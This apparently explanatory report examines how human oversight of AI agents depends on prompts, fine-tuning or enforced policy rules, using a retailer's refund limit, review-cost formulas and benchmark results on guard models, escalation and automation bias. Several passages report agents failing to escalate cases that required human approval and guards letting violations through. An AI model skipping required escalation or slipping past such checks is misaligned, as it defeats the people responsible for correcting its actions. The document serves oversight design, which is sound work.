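Restoring a failed policy engine, rewording a prompt and relabelling training claims are all oversight work, but they happen at different times and need different skills. This suggests assigning people to oversee an agent according to how its builders set its behaviour. The argument is that oversight belongs where a person can change the outcome, and that prompts, weights and enforced rules differ in how easily people can read and reverse them and in how certain their effect is. Agents governed by each of the three would therefore need human work at different times and in different amounts.

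The claim about the timing of oversight holds up fairly well, but the claim about the amount is much weaker, because the stakes of an action and the agent's measured reliability usually matter more than how it was built.

### Where a person can change the outcome

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a design for software built around agents, calls for review wherever human judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the result. Routine work within declared limits goes ahead without review. This rules out a lot of reviewing, such as repeating a comparison that code has already made.

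The reviewer also has to see the detail that could be wrong. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. The plan "Refund the customer for the blender" looks the same whether the amount field contains $60 or $600.

None of this depends on the kind of agent. The kind matters only if it affects what people can read, reverse or rely on.

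### Readable, reversible and certain in effect

Anyone can read a rule in a prompt, but nobody can read one in a model's weights. It is less clear whether people can read enforced rules, because a policy engine often needs them as code. The LeanGuard policies for three customer-service domains contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A model drafted them and people corrected them, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs would not catch a mistake made at that stage. A refunds manager could check the original policy but probably not the Lean version, so she would need to see examples of what the engine allows and blocks.

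Reversibility can mean restoring a trained agent's old behaviour or moving the agent on to a new rule. A retailer that has kept an old adapter can restore the old behaviour quickly, but moving the agent on to a new rule is much harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, when they trained models to follow a policy without having it in the prompt. Their policies were synthetic documents with nested if-then rules. With the policy in its prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 53% of the tasks in the hardest setting they used for training. After fine-tuning on 30,000 worked examples, it completed 36% without the policy. Extra training on material generated from the policy raised that to 47%.

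Liu and colleagues then gave the trained models new rules. When the new rules replaced the whole policy, success was 0–2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5–8% with the extra training. When they changed only part of it, success was 0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9–25% with the extra training. Scores on a general test of instruction-following barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem. If the retailer trains a 30-day refund limit into an agent and later extends it to 60 days for Christmas in the agent's prompt, the agent may well keep applying the old limit.

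Training can work better than prompting. The older Qwen2.5 model completed 1% of the same tasks with the policy in its prompt but 85% after the full training. All these figures come from single runs on one-message tasks, so their exact values are uncertain. However, the failure to adopt new rules was consistent across training sets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples.

An enforced rule has the most certain effect, but only on the actions it covers. With LeanGuard, agents made no calls that its rules forbade. A model that judged the same conversations against the full written policy still flagged 5.6% of them, or 6.5% when the engine explained its refusals to the agent, compared with 9.7% without LeanGuard. Some of the flags were the judge's mistakes, including 18 on roaming activations that the engine had correctly allowed because the phone was abroad. Others concerned requirements that the Lean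 rules did not include.

Checks on tool calls also cannot stop an agent from writing something harmful. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks meant to produce a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

### What people check, and when

The kind of agent does affect when people should check it. A bad prompt is quick to fix, so a team can review a sample of live cases and learn from them, provided the mistakes are tolerable. A bad training set takes longer to repair, so the team should do more of its checking before release. A bad rule in a policy engine affects every matching case, so people should test rules before they go live and then look for cases the rules don't cover.

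| Kind of agent | What people check | When | How often | What they typically miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | The wording, repeated test runs and a sample of live traces | Before an edit goes live, then during use | After every change of prompt or model, plus a regular live sample | Rare failures, and rules that depend on facts the agent cannot see |
| Fine-tuned | Training examples, labels, and tests both on and off the task | Mostly before release | For every new version, plus a live sample that grows when cases change | Side effects that nobody tested for, and mistakes shared by training and test labels |
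| Policy-governed | The rules, the records they rely on, stopped actions and a sample of allowed ones | When someone writes or changes a rule, and whenever the engine holds an action | For every rule change and every held action, plus a regular sample of allowed ones | Cases the rules do not cover, and actions the agent should have taken but did not |

The table does not specify hours of oversight. An agent that drafts replies for staff to edit and an agent that sends payments could be in the same row, but the second clearly needs more attention.

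### The closest direct comparison

AgentPolicyForge comes closest to testing the methods against each other. Shang and colleagues used it to build PolicyGym, a set of policy tests in simulated applications whose databases they could reset after each run. The policies came from ten families, such as caps on amounts, prohibited hours and bans on using other people's records. Every violation involved a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would not have caught any of them.

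One model wrote the requests, some of them designed to provoke a violation. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, acted as the agent and proposed tool calls. In the guard setups, a third model judged each call before it ran, using the policy text, the request and the visible state of the database. This guard was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Shang and colleagues trained over ten rounds. Each round added new examples, including violations the guard had missed and compliant calls it had wrongly blocked.

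The main test had 1,070 cases, half of them violations, from scenarios related to the training data but not used in it. Another 304 cases came from groups of scenarios that were not in the training data. A person who reviewed 100 cases without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 98.

| Setup | Violations, related scenarios | Compliant requests refused or blocked, related scenarios | Violations, new groups | Compliant requests refused or blocked, new groups |
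|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.50% | 0.00% | 99.34% | 0.00% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% | 13.16% | 9.21% |
| Guard before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| Guard trained on model-made labels | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |
| Guard trained on rule-derived labels | 11.40% | 6.54% | 11.18% | 2.63% |

The top row is high by design, because in every violating case an agent without the policy had already proposed a forbidden call. Adding the policy to the prompt prevented most violations. The trained guard did better on both measures, but the untrained guard let through more violations than the prompt did. So moving the check into a separate model was not enough on its own, at least with a guard this small.

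A guard trained on labels from another model missed fewer violations, while one trained on labels from an executable rule checker blocked fewer compliant requests. Each guard also generated its own training examples, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In the released data, the labelling model accepted 180 calls that the rule checker marked as violations and rejected only 11 that the checker passed. The guard trained on the model's labels was stricter even though those labels were more lenient.

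### How the blocking threshold changes the workload

The more revealing result for human oversight is that training mostly taught the guard to block calls it was already flagging. The guard could answer "verify" instead of "block", but in the main test only "block" stopped a call. Before any training, it flagged 96.67% of the violating calls in related scenarios with "verify" or something stronger, compared with 96.84% after training.

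Shang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every flag stopped the call. The untrained guard would have let through 3.18% of violations and blocked 14.58% of compliant requests, compared with 2.99% and 12.52% for the trained guard. Making every flag stop the call would therefore have reduced violations more than ten rounds of training did.

For the retailer, this decision affects staff time. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 monthly claims would lead to a violation, and the trained guard performs as it did in this test. If the retailer stops only the claims marked "block", it lets through about eight violations and stops about 740 legitimate claims. If it stops every flagged claim, it lets through about three violations and stops about 1,240 legitimate claims. At three minutes each, reviewing the extra 500 legitimate claims would take 25 hours a month. The agent and the guard are the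 same in both cases, so the kind of agent cannot explain the difference in workload.

Shang and colleagues did not measure human work or test whether people would judge the flagged calls correctly. They also never fine-tuned the agent itself, so their results don't show how much oversight a fine-tuned agent needs. The main comparison leaves out an agent with both the policy in its prompt and a guard, a setup many organisations would probably choose.

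The numbers may also not hold in other settings, because the policies were synthetic, a reviewer could identify each violation from a single call, and the training used one random seed. The study did not compare the guard with a complete set of executable checks, which should do better wherever someone can write the rules as code. In a small trial on 180 cases from other kinds of software, training reduced violations from 20.0% to 2.2% but increased wrongly blocked calls from 34.4% to 47.8%.

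A second comparison weakens the link between the kind of agent and its reliability. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ToolGuard's code checks and its own checking model on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 and two other agents. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed on all four runs.

| Agent's model | Policy in prompt only | With code checks | With a checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
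| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks helped GPT-5.4 but made the other two models less reliable, because they blocked too many legitimate changes. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and these checks could not read the conversation. Claude with only a prompt also did better than GPT-5.4 with either kind of check. A supervisor who knew only which of these two agents had enforced rules would have guessed wrong about which needed more oversight.

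### Consequence and reversibility

A more basic objection is that oversight should depend on what an action can do, whoever or whatever proposes it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, c the loss from a wrong action that goes through, and h the cost of one review. Reviewing an action pays for itself when:

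p × d × c > h

Suppose a review costs $4, reviewers catch 70% of wrong refunds, and the retailer cannot recover a refund once it has paid it. If 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewing a refund is worthwhile when it is above about $571. If a better-built agent halves the error rate, the threshold rises to about $1,143.

The way an agent is built affects p. In AgentPolicyForge, going from a prompt to a trained guard cut violations by a little under half. The loss c can vary far more, since the same agent might handle refunds of $5 and $5,000. The loss also depends on whether the action can be reversed, because a wrong payment costs little if the retailer can cancel it the next morning. The size of the refund will therefore usually decide whether a person should review it, and the kind of agent will only change the threshold for review.

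The exception is an error that code makes impossible, since p is then zero whatever the amount. The formula also measures every harm in money, which makes little sense when a mistake could injure someone or violate their rights.

For irreversible actions, the timing of review also depends on the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that actions such as payments and emails to outsiders need approval beforehand if reviewing them afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It proposes that, while an action awaits approval, the system hold only the steps that depend on that action and continue with the rest. In the refund pipeline, a "we have paid you" reply would wait for approval of the payment, but the system could still update the stock records.

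### What published frameworks use instead

No published framework appears to grade oversight by whether an agent relies on a prompt, fine-tuning or enforced rules, though one may exist. The closest ones use other criteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and send irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain ones to people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

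The Singapore document adds that developers can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Demonstrated reliability is a better basis for setting oversight than the kind of agent, which is at most a rough guide to reliability. If the retailer has measured its classifier's error rate on recent claims, knowing that the classifier was fine-tuned helps little in deciding how many claims to review.

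Practitioners seem to think in similar terms, though they do not always apply them well. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. Risk and complexity are good reasons to watch an agent more closely. Time pressure leads people to watch less closely, even though it does not make the agent safer.

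The nearest published division by method, in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses a different set of three: prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper, a survey of systems in which people and agents work together, describes prompting as flexible but brittle. Supervised fine-tuning gives more consistent behaviour, but it costs more and can teach only what the collected examples cover. Reinforcement learning suits long tasks but needs a reward that captures what people want. The survey leaves out enforced policy, probably because it is about how agents learn to collaborate and not about how to restrain them.

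The same survey includes a five-level scale of human involvement, from full automation to work that people drive throughout. Zou and colleagues base the levels on how much human input a task needs and do not assign any level to a method, so a prompted agent could be at either end of the scale.

### Agents that combine the methods

The available evidence does not support another objection, that sorting agents into kinds is pointless because most deployed agents combine all three methods. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, so at most six could have combined all three. Teams told the researchers that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. The interviews took place in 2025 and most of the teams were in the Americas, so practice elsewhere or since then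 may differ.

It is more convincing to claim only that many agents are of more than one kind, even if few are all three. Several of the teams combined prompts with limits outside the model, such as read-only access, restricted interfaces to live systems, or rule-based checks before a change took effect. Of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning, four also used off-the-shelf models in the same system.

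The retailer can deal with this by classifying rules instead of agents. Its payment agent might have a prompt that sets the tone of its messages, weights that determine what behaviour it treats as suspicious, and code that enforces the $200 limit. Each rule then has its own place in the table above. The retailer tests the tone after each prompt edit, the fraud judgement before deploying each new version, and the limit after each code change. This takes more record-keeping than one label per agent, but it also shows which rules exist only in a prompt even though a mistake would be expensive.

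### Counting the hours

"Amount of oversight" also combines different kinds of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, identified four: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, monitoring it, and reviewing the result. Counting only monitoring and review leaves out the work done beforehand to prepare an agent well.

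The ranking of the three kinds can even reverse, depending on the period. The hours below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Agent | Hours to prepare | Hours per month in use | Total after one month | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 5 | 40 | 45 | 485 |
| Fine-tuned | 120 | 15 | 135 | 300 |
| Policy-governed | 80 | 25 | 105 | 380 |

The prompt-based agent needs the least work in the first month but the most over a year. If the retailer has to retrain the fine-tuned agent every three months, and each new version takes another 120 hours, that agent's annual total rises to 660 hours, the highest of all. How often products, prices and fraud tactics change could therefore matter more than the method.

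Hours spent on preparation and hours spent on supervision also cannot replace each other. A day that a specialist spends on the labelling guide may prevent a mistake on thousands of claims, but it cannot stop a payment that goes wrong months later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about consent screens: people who can exercise control only before the work starts cannot withdraw permission or stop an action halfway through. However many hours the retailer spends on preparation, it still needs someone with the authority to halt payments, including at night and on weekends.

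## Writing a policy for agents

Suppose the retailer's $200 limit began as the line "Large refunds need approval" in the staff handbook. OpenAI's guide to building agents also gives large refunds as an example of a decision to pass to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Employees can follow the rule because they know roughly what counts as large and which manager to ask. Somebody has to settle both points, and several others missing from the handbook, before a policy engine can apply it.

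### Turning a sentence into a rule

"Refund" could mean money returned to a card, store credit or a waived delivery charge. "Large" could describe one payment or everything the retailer has paid back on an order. "Approval" could come from a manager or from the employee who handled the claim. The retailer decides to count money and store credit as refunds, and to require approval from a supervisor who has not worked on the claim. It also decides to add up all refunds on the same order, because an agent could otherwise pay $300 as two refunds of $150 without asking anyone.

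The retailer has to define each term using facts that software can look up, and name the system that holds them. The order total and any earlier refunds should come from the payment records, since the first agent may have misread the customer's message. The approval record needs to include the supervisor's identity and the exact amount. Without the amount, approval for $250 might also cover $2,500 if the agent changes the proposal afterwards.

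The rule also needs exceptions. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 rules from coding projects for their policy engine, 214 of the translations, about a third, used "unless" to encode an exception. The retailer wants an exception for product recalls, where it has already agreed to refund everyone. This exception needs to list the products it covers and give an end date for each.

The handbook line has now become:

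> If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order, in money or store credit, above $200, hold it until a refunds supervisor who has not worked on the claim approves the amount. This does not apply to products on the current recall list.

### Where ambiguity survives

Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. Robohub reports that researchers who asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement found that the task required unexpected thought. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) offers four tests for finding gaps in a clause, and the refund rule fails all four.

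| Test | What it asks | A gap in the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | A goodwill payment may not belong to any order |
| Boundary | Does it cover the edge cases? | An earlier refund may have failed and returned to the retailer |
| Composition | Does it work with the other clauses? | An agent might cancel an order and create a new one, so that the total starts again from zero |
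| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | A supervisor who answered a quick question may or may not have "worked on" the claim |

Cao applied these tests to the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench before looking at any agent's behaviour, and found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin, and its policy leaves unclear whether an upgraded ticket can then be changed. On the seven airline tasks that such gaps affected, three models succeeded in 37% of runs, compared with 51% on the other tasks. GPT-5, the strongest on the other tasks, dropped the most, from 64.5% to 32.1%. Cao takes this as a sign that the tasks were ambiguous and not just harder. That is plausible, but seven tasks is a small sample, and deciding which readings of a policy are defensible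 takes judgement.

The retail gaps caused no failures because the tools closed them. The policy lets an agent modify an order once but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. A successful modification changes the order's status, though, and the tools then reject further attempts. The retailer could close the cancelled-order gap in a similar way, by linking the new order to the old one in its database.

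The benchmark's maintainers later changed the instructions or answers for all seven tasks but did not change the policy. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same upgrade clause now have opposite answers. A retailer that settles disputed refunds one at a time risks the same inconsistency, so it should add the missing sentence to its policy.

Real policies can be vaguer still. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios built around ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, such as what makes an item "unused". Four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. When the researchers repeated a sample, each model's runs agreed with one another between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time. The researchers designed every scenario to have several defensible outcomes, so these rates do not describe ordinary returns. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible in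 ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially, so a better model would probably not solve the problem. Giving the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity raised its score for following the policy by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

The retailer can measure how ambiguous its own rule is. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures ambiguity by having several raters apply a policy to concrete cases and averaging their disagreement. For example, five supervisors could separately decide 20 old claims under the draft rule. If they split three to two on goodwill payments, the clause on those payments needs another sentence.

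Some vagueness is useful because it lets a rule cover situations nobody foresaw. The retailer might deliberately leave "exceptional hardship" undefined. The rule should then send hardship claims to a person, since an agent may reach different decisions on identical claims.

### Choosing what the software does

When a proposed action meets the rule's conditions, the engine can allow it, block it or escalate it. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts permitted actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility.

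| Tier | Kind of action | Example in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | Look up an order |
| Notify | Medium-risk; goes ahead, and an operator knows about it | Issue $30 of store credit that the retailer can cancel |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | Pay $340 to a customer's card |

Read literally, the "or" in the last row would make the retailer send thousands of small refunds for approval, because even a $15 card refund is hard to recover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same problem. Its formula escalates an action if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. For small payments, the retailer has to give the amount more weight than the irreversibility.

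A policy should block actions that no supervisor may authorise, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and escalate actions that somebody might reasonably allow. AWS recommends filtering out policy violations automatically, so that reviewers see mainly the ambiguous cases.

The agent should not have the final say on whether to escalate. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested two small models on 166 profiles of new employees, 43 of which required human approval. Qwen2.5 identified these 43 as riskier but sent none of them to a person. Llama 3.1 sent all 43, along with others that did not need approval. The researchers then added software that set a minimum level of scrutiny, which the model could raise but not lower. With this software, both models sent all 43 cases to a person. That result follows largely from the design, and the researchers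 say the guarantee does not cover a faulty policy or corrupted data. The same design would let the refund agent escalate a suspicious $90 claim but never pay a $340 one on its own.

Every escalation needs a named person or role responsible for the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that without one, escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict. The retailer makes the supervisor on duty responsible for individual claims and the head of refunds responsible for the rule. As AWS advises, each request shows the supervisor the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps taken so far. The system logs who decided, when and why.

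The rule must also cover what happens when the supervisor is absent. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a large refund, the system should keep holding the money and tell the customer about the delay. If it approved claims automatically when time ran out, large refunds would go through without review on the busiest days.

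### How large is "large"?

The retailer can check whether $200 is a sensible limit with the earlier test, that a review should prevent more loss than it costs. Here p is again the chance that a refund is wrong and d the chance that a reviewer notices, while L is the loss if a wrong refund goes through and c the cost of one review. The expected loss is pL without review and p(1 − d)L with it, so review saves money when:

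p × d × L > c

The retailer should therefore escalate refunds above c/(p × d), assuming it cannot recover a wrong payment. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for checking data that software has read from documents.

If 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers notice 60% of the mistakes and a review costs $4, the limit is about $333. If reviewers notice only 20%, it rises to $1,000. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold by counting only the reviewer's time as the cost of escalation, which in effect assumes that the reviewer is always right and would give a limit of $200. The retailer's existing $200 limit is therefore right only if its supervisors catch every mistake.

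If reviewers perform poorly, raising the limit saves money on reviews that achieve little, but it does not make the payments safer. Giving supervisors better information, such as the order history beside the claim, may help more than changing the limit.

Reviewers also refuse legitimate claims. Let f be the share of legitimate claims they wrongly refuse, and K the cost of each refusal in complaints and lost customers. The condition becomes:

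p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

With 60% detection, a 3% rate of wrong refusals and a cost of $50 for each one, the limit rises from $333 to about $456. The effect can be much larger if the cost grows with the claim. If each wrong refusal costs half the value of the refund, review saves 1.2 cents per dollar of refund by catching mistakes but loses about 1.5 cents, so it does not pay at any amount. Even a low rate of wrong refusals matters because legitimate claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one.

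The formula leaves out several things:

- **Different risks.** Fraudsters may prefer large claims, so p can rise with the amount. An agent's own estimate of its confidence helps only if it is accurate.
- **Workload.** Reviewers become less reliable as escalations accumulate, according to the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Lowering the limit can therefore lower d for every claim in the queue.
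- **Delay.** In a field experiment at Alibaba, one group of chats that passed from an AI agent to a person lasted 40.8% longer than comparable chats that people handled throughout. Human help was also much less effective once the customer was upset, as *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports.
- **Repeated mistakes.** A fault that overpays 500 customers by $150 each costs $75,000, but no single payment exceeds the limit.

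The retailer can deal with the last problem with a second rule that limits the daily total for refunds with the same stated reason. It should also estimate how many cases each proposed limit would send to review. If 6% of its 10,000 monthly claims exceed $200 and 3% exceed $333, a $200 limit would lead to 600 reviews a month and a $333 limit to 300.

### Who writes the rule, and in what form

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) analysed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. They describe policies along five dimensions, which the retailer can use to check that it has made every design choice.

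| Dimension | Main options | Choice for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author | End user, developer or administrator, security expert, or a model with human review | The head of refunds decides the rule and a developer encodes it |
| Granularity | All actions of a kind, one tool, a particular action and its values, or rules that adapt to context | The payment tool, with conditions on the amount and order |
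| Enforcement | The model's own compliance, a second model, separate software or the operating system | Code at the payment step |
| Representation | Ordinary language, a settings file, a specialised language, program code or a list of permissions | A sentence for staff and a settings file for the engine |
| Lifecycle, which they call "temporality" | Fixed before deployment, set for each session or changed during a run | Fixed, with dated versions |

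Researchers and companies make different assumptions about who writes policies. End users write four of the policy layers in the production systems, but none of the policies in the 13 research papers on policy writing. In four of the papers, a model drafts the policy and a person reviews it, but no production system works this way. Developers and administrators are the most common authors in both the papers and the production systems.

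These choices also tend to go together. Wang and colleagues argue that end users write rules in ordinary language, so they must rely on the model to comply, while developers can enforce rules with software. Their own classification only partly supports this, because software enforces two of the four end-user layers, a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and permission settings in Copilot's command-line tool. End users can apparently get firm enforcement for a simple list, but a rule with conditions and exceptions usually needs a developer. The head of refunds faces the same difficulty, since she knows what the rule should do but cannot write it in code.

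### Having a model extract the rules

A model could do some of that translation. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a system that starts from documents a software team already has, such as product requirements and technical designs. A model picks out sentences that state a rule and sorts them into four groups: inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should reject, outputs it may produce and outputs it may not. A second model checks the result. The system then adds examples from the documents and links each rule to its source.

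The system uses these rules to write two prompts for guard models, one to judge the agent's inputs and one to judge its outputs. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or request changes. The finished controls are still prompts, so they lack the certainty of a policy written in code.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on two internal company projects, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. Each had 100 test inputs and 100 test outputs. GPT-4o judged 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs correctly for human resources, and 70% and 68% for security operations. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence. But a guard that is wrong in more than a quarter of test cases is unsuitable for enforcing a payment limit, which ordinary code can check exactly. The accuracy figures also don't distinguish between harmful requests that the guard allowed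 and legitimate ones that it blocked.

Finding the rules was harder than applying them. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules in the policy that security engineers had written for human resources and 19.4% of those in the policy for security operations. Newer models may do better, but an engineer who reads only the model's draft can correct a bad rule and still not notice a missing one. The engineers in the study deployed both prompts after minimal changes, which saved them time but does not show that the drafts were complete.

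### Checking a machine-translated rule

A person who checks a translation should start from the original policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which is whether every requirement has a rule, from faithfulness, which is whether every rule matches the requirement it came from. Its method splits the policy into numbered requirements and links each rule to one of them. For the refund policy, a reviewer using the numbered list would quickly see if the model had left out the ban on supervisors approving claims they had worked on.

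The reviewer should then check that the rule refers to data that exists. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that models can invent entities or assume nonexistent attributes, and have had particular trouble with policies with several clauses. Suppose the translated rule reads a "total refunded" field that the retailer's database lacks. If the engine treats the missing value as zero, it will ignore every earlier refund.

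A rule that the engine accepts can still have the wrong meaning, as with the telecom rule on overdue bills. Zheng and colleagues' engine accepted translations of all 607 rules, only two of which needed a second attempt. Two models cross-checked all the translations for correctness, and people reviewed 100 of them.

Back-translation can help a reviewer who does not read code. A model turns the coded rule back into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original. If the translation reads "refunds of $200 or more need approval", the head of refunds can see that it should say "more than $200". In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the model that writes the back-translation is not given the original wording, so it cannot repeat it. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model also makes a separate comparison,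 and each flagged rule goes to a person with its source sentence.

Two models can still misunderstand a policy in the same way. Ambiguous wording makes this more likely, and *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that such wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. If both models take "order" to mean a single parcel, the back-translation may look perfect even though the rule allows $200 for each of two parcels from the same purchase. Only a test with two parcels would reveal the mistake.

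### Tests, versions and a review date

The head of refunds should write the expected results before anyone runs the rule, so that the code does not influence her answers. Cases near the limit and cases involving exceptions are the most useful.

| Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $200.00, with no earlier refund | Allow |
| $200.01, with no earlier refund | Hold |
| $120, after a $100 refund on another parcel from the same order | Hold |
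| $340, and the approving supervisor handled the claim | Hold |
| $340, and a different supervisor approved that amount | Allow |
| $340, for a product on the recall list | Allow |
| $340, one day after that product's recall entry ended | Hold |
| $50, while the payment records are unavailable | Hold |

The list needs cases where the engine should allow the payment, because otherwise an engine that held every payment would pass. After these tests, the retailer can run the rule on last month's claims without acting on its decisions. This trial shows whether the number of held claims matches the forecast and which legitimate claims the rule would delay. The retailer should repeat the tests and the trial whenever the rule, the engine or the records the engine reads change.

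Each version record should include the wording, the code, the test results, and who approved the change and why. The engine should log which version it used for each decision. A change also needs a start date and a rule for pending claims. If the limit drops from $333 to $200 on Monday, staff need to know whether a $250 claim from Friday requires approval.

People who write policies may not fill in these details without help. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) gave five legal, security and AI specialists 102 draft policies on what AI systems may say. The specialists discussed and merged the drafts, and a sixth participant with real authority in the organisation made the final decisions. The set shrank to 80, mainly because many drafts overlapped. The participants largely ignored the fields for the version, the type of reply and the exception to raise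 after a violation. Three lawyers in a second trial also left such fields empty and copied the files into Word to edit them.

Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can add the missing fields later. That works for a version number, which software can assign. But choosing the reply type includes deciding whether to refuse a request or pass it to a person, and for refunds that decision belongs to the rule's owner. The trials were small, but they suggest that a policy form should include plain-language questions for the owner about such choices.

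The retailer sets a review date six months ahead, with an earlier review if it adds a new kind of product or supervisors start approving nearly every held claim. If nobody does the review on time, the $200 limit should stay in force while the system alerts its owner. The recall exception should expire on its end date, because an exception left in place after it is needed lets large refunds through without approval.

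## What human reviewers catch, and how much they can review

Refunds above the $200 limit wait for a supervisor, but the limit doesn't affect how carefully she reviews them. The log looks the same whether she spends ten minutes on a $340 refund or approves it at once.

A recorded approval shows only that somebody gave permission. The review could have changed the outcome only if the reviewer met the conditions for oversight set out earlier. Most importantly, she had to see the facts that would reveal a mistake while she could still refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to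 run.

The detection rate, the share of wrong refunds that a supervisor stops, is a more useful measure of her reviewing than her approval rate. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a perfect supervisor approves 98% of all refunds and one who never checks approves 100%, so their approval rates barely differ.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and justified trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a refund because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

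Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. It builds up over the day, whereas automation bias can affect even a reviewer's first decision of the day.

The evidence for automation bias is mixed. The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work like their own, so an experienced refunds supervisor may do better than the average participant.

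A supervisor may also check less because the agent really has improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that separates this justified trust from over-trust. Let q be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost if it gets through. The checking time that minimises total cost is:

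V = κ ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

When q is below q₀, checking is not worthwhile. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes q₀ about 0.85%. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to four. The share of work with an undetected error remains 0.85%, even though the reviewer checks less. But if she believes the error rate is 1% when it is still 10%, she checks for less than a minute and lets through errors in 8.5% of the work.

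Approvals rise in both cases, so the retailer has to measure the errors that get through. Lijo's experiment supports the over-trust half of the model, but its reviewers were AI models. When the reviewer was told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

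### Reviews of agent-written code

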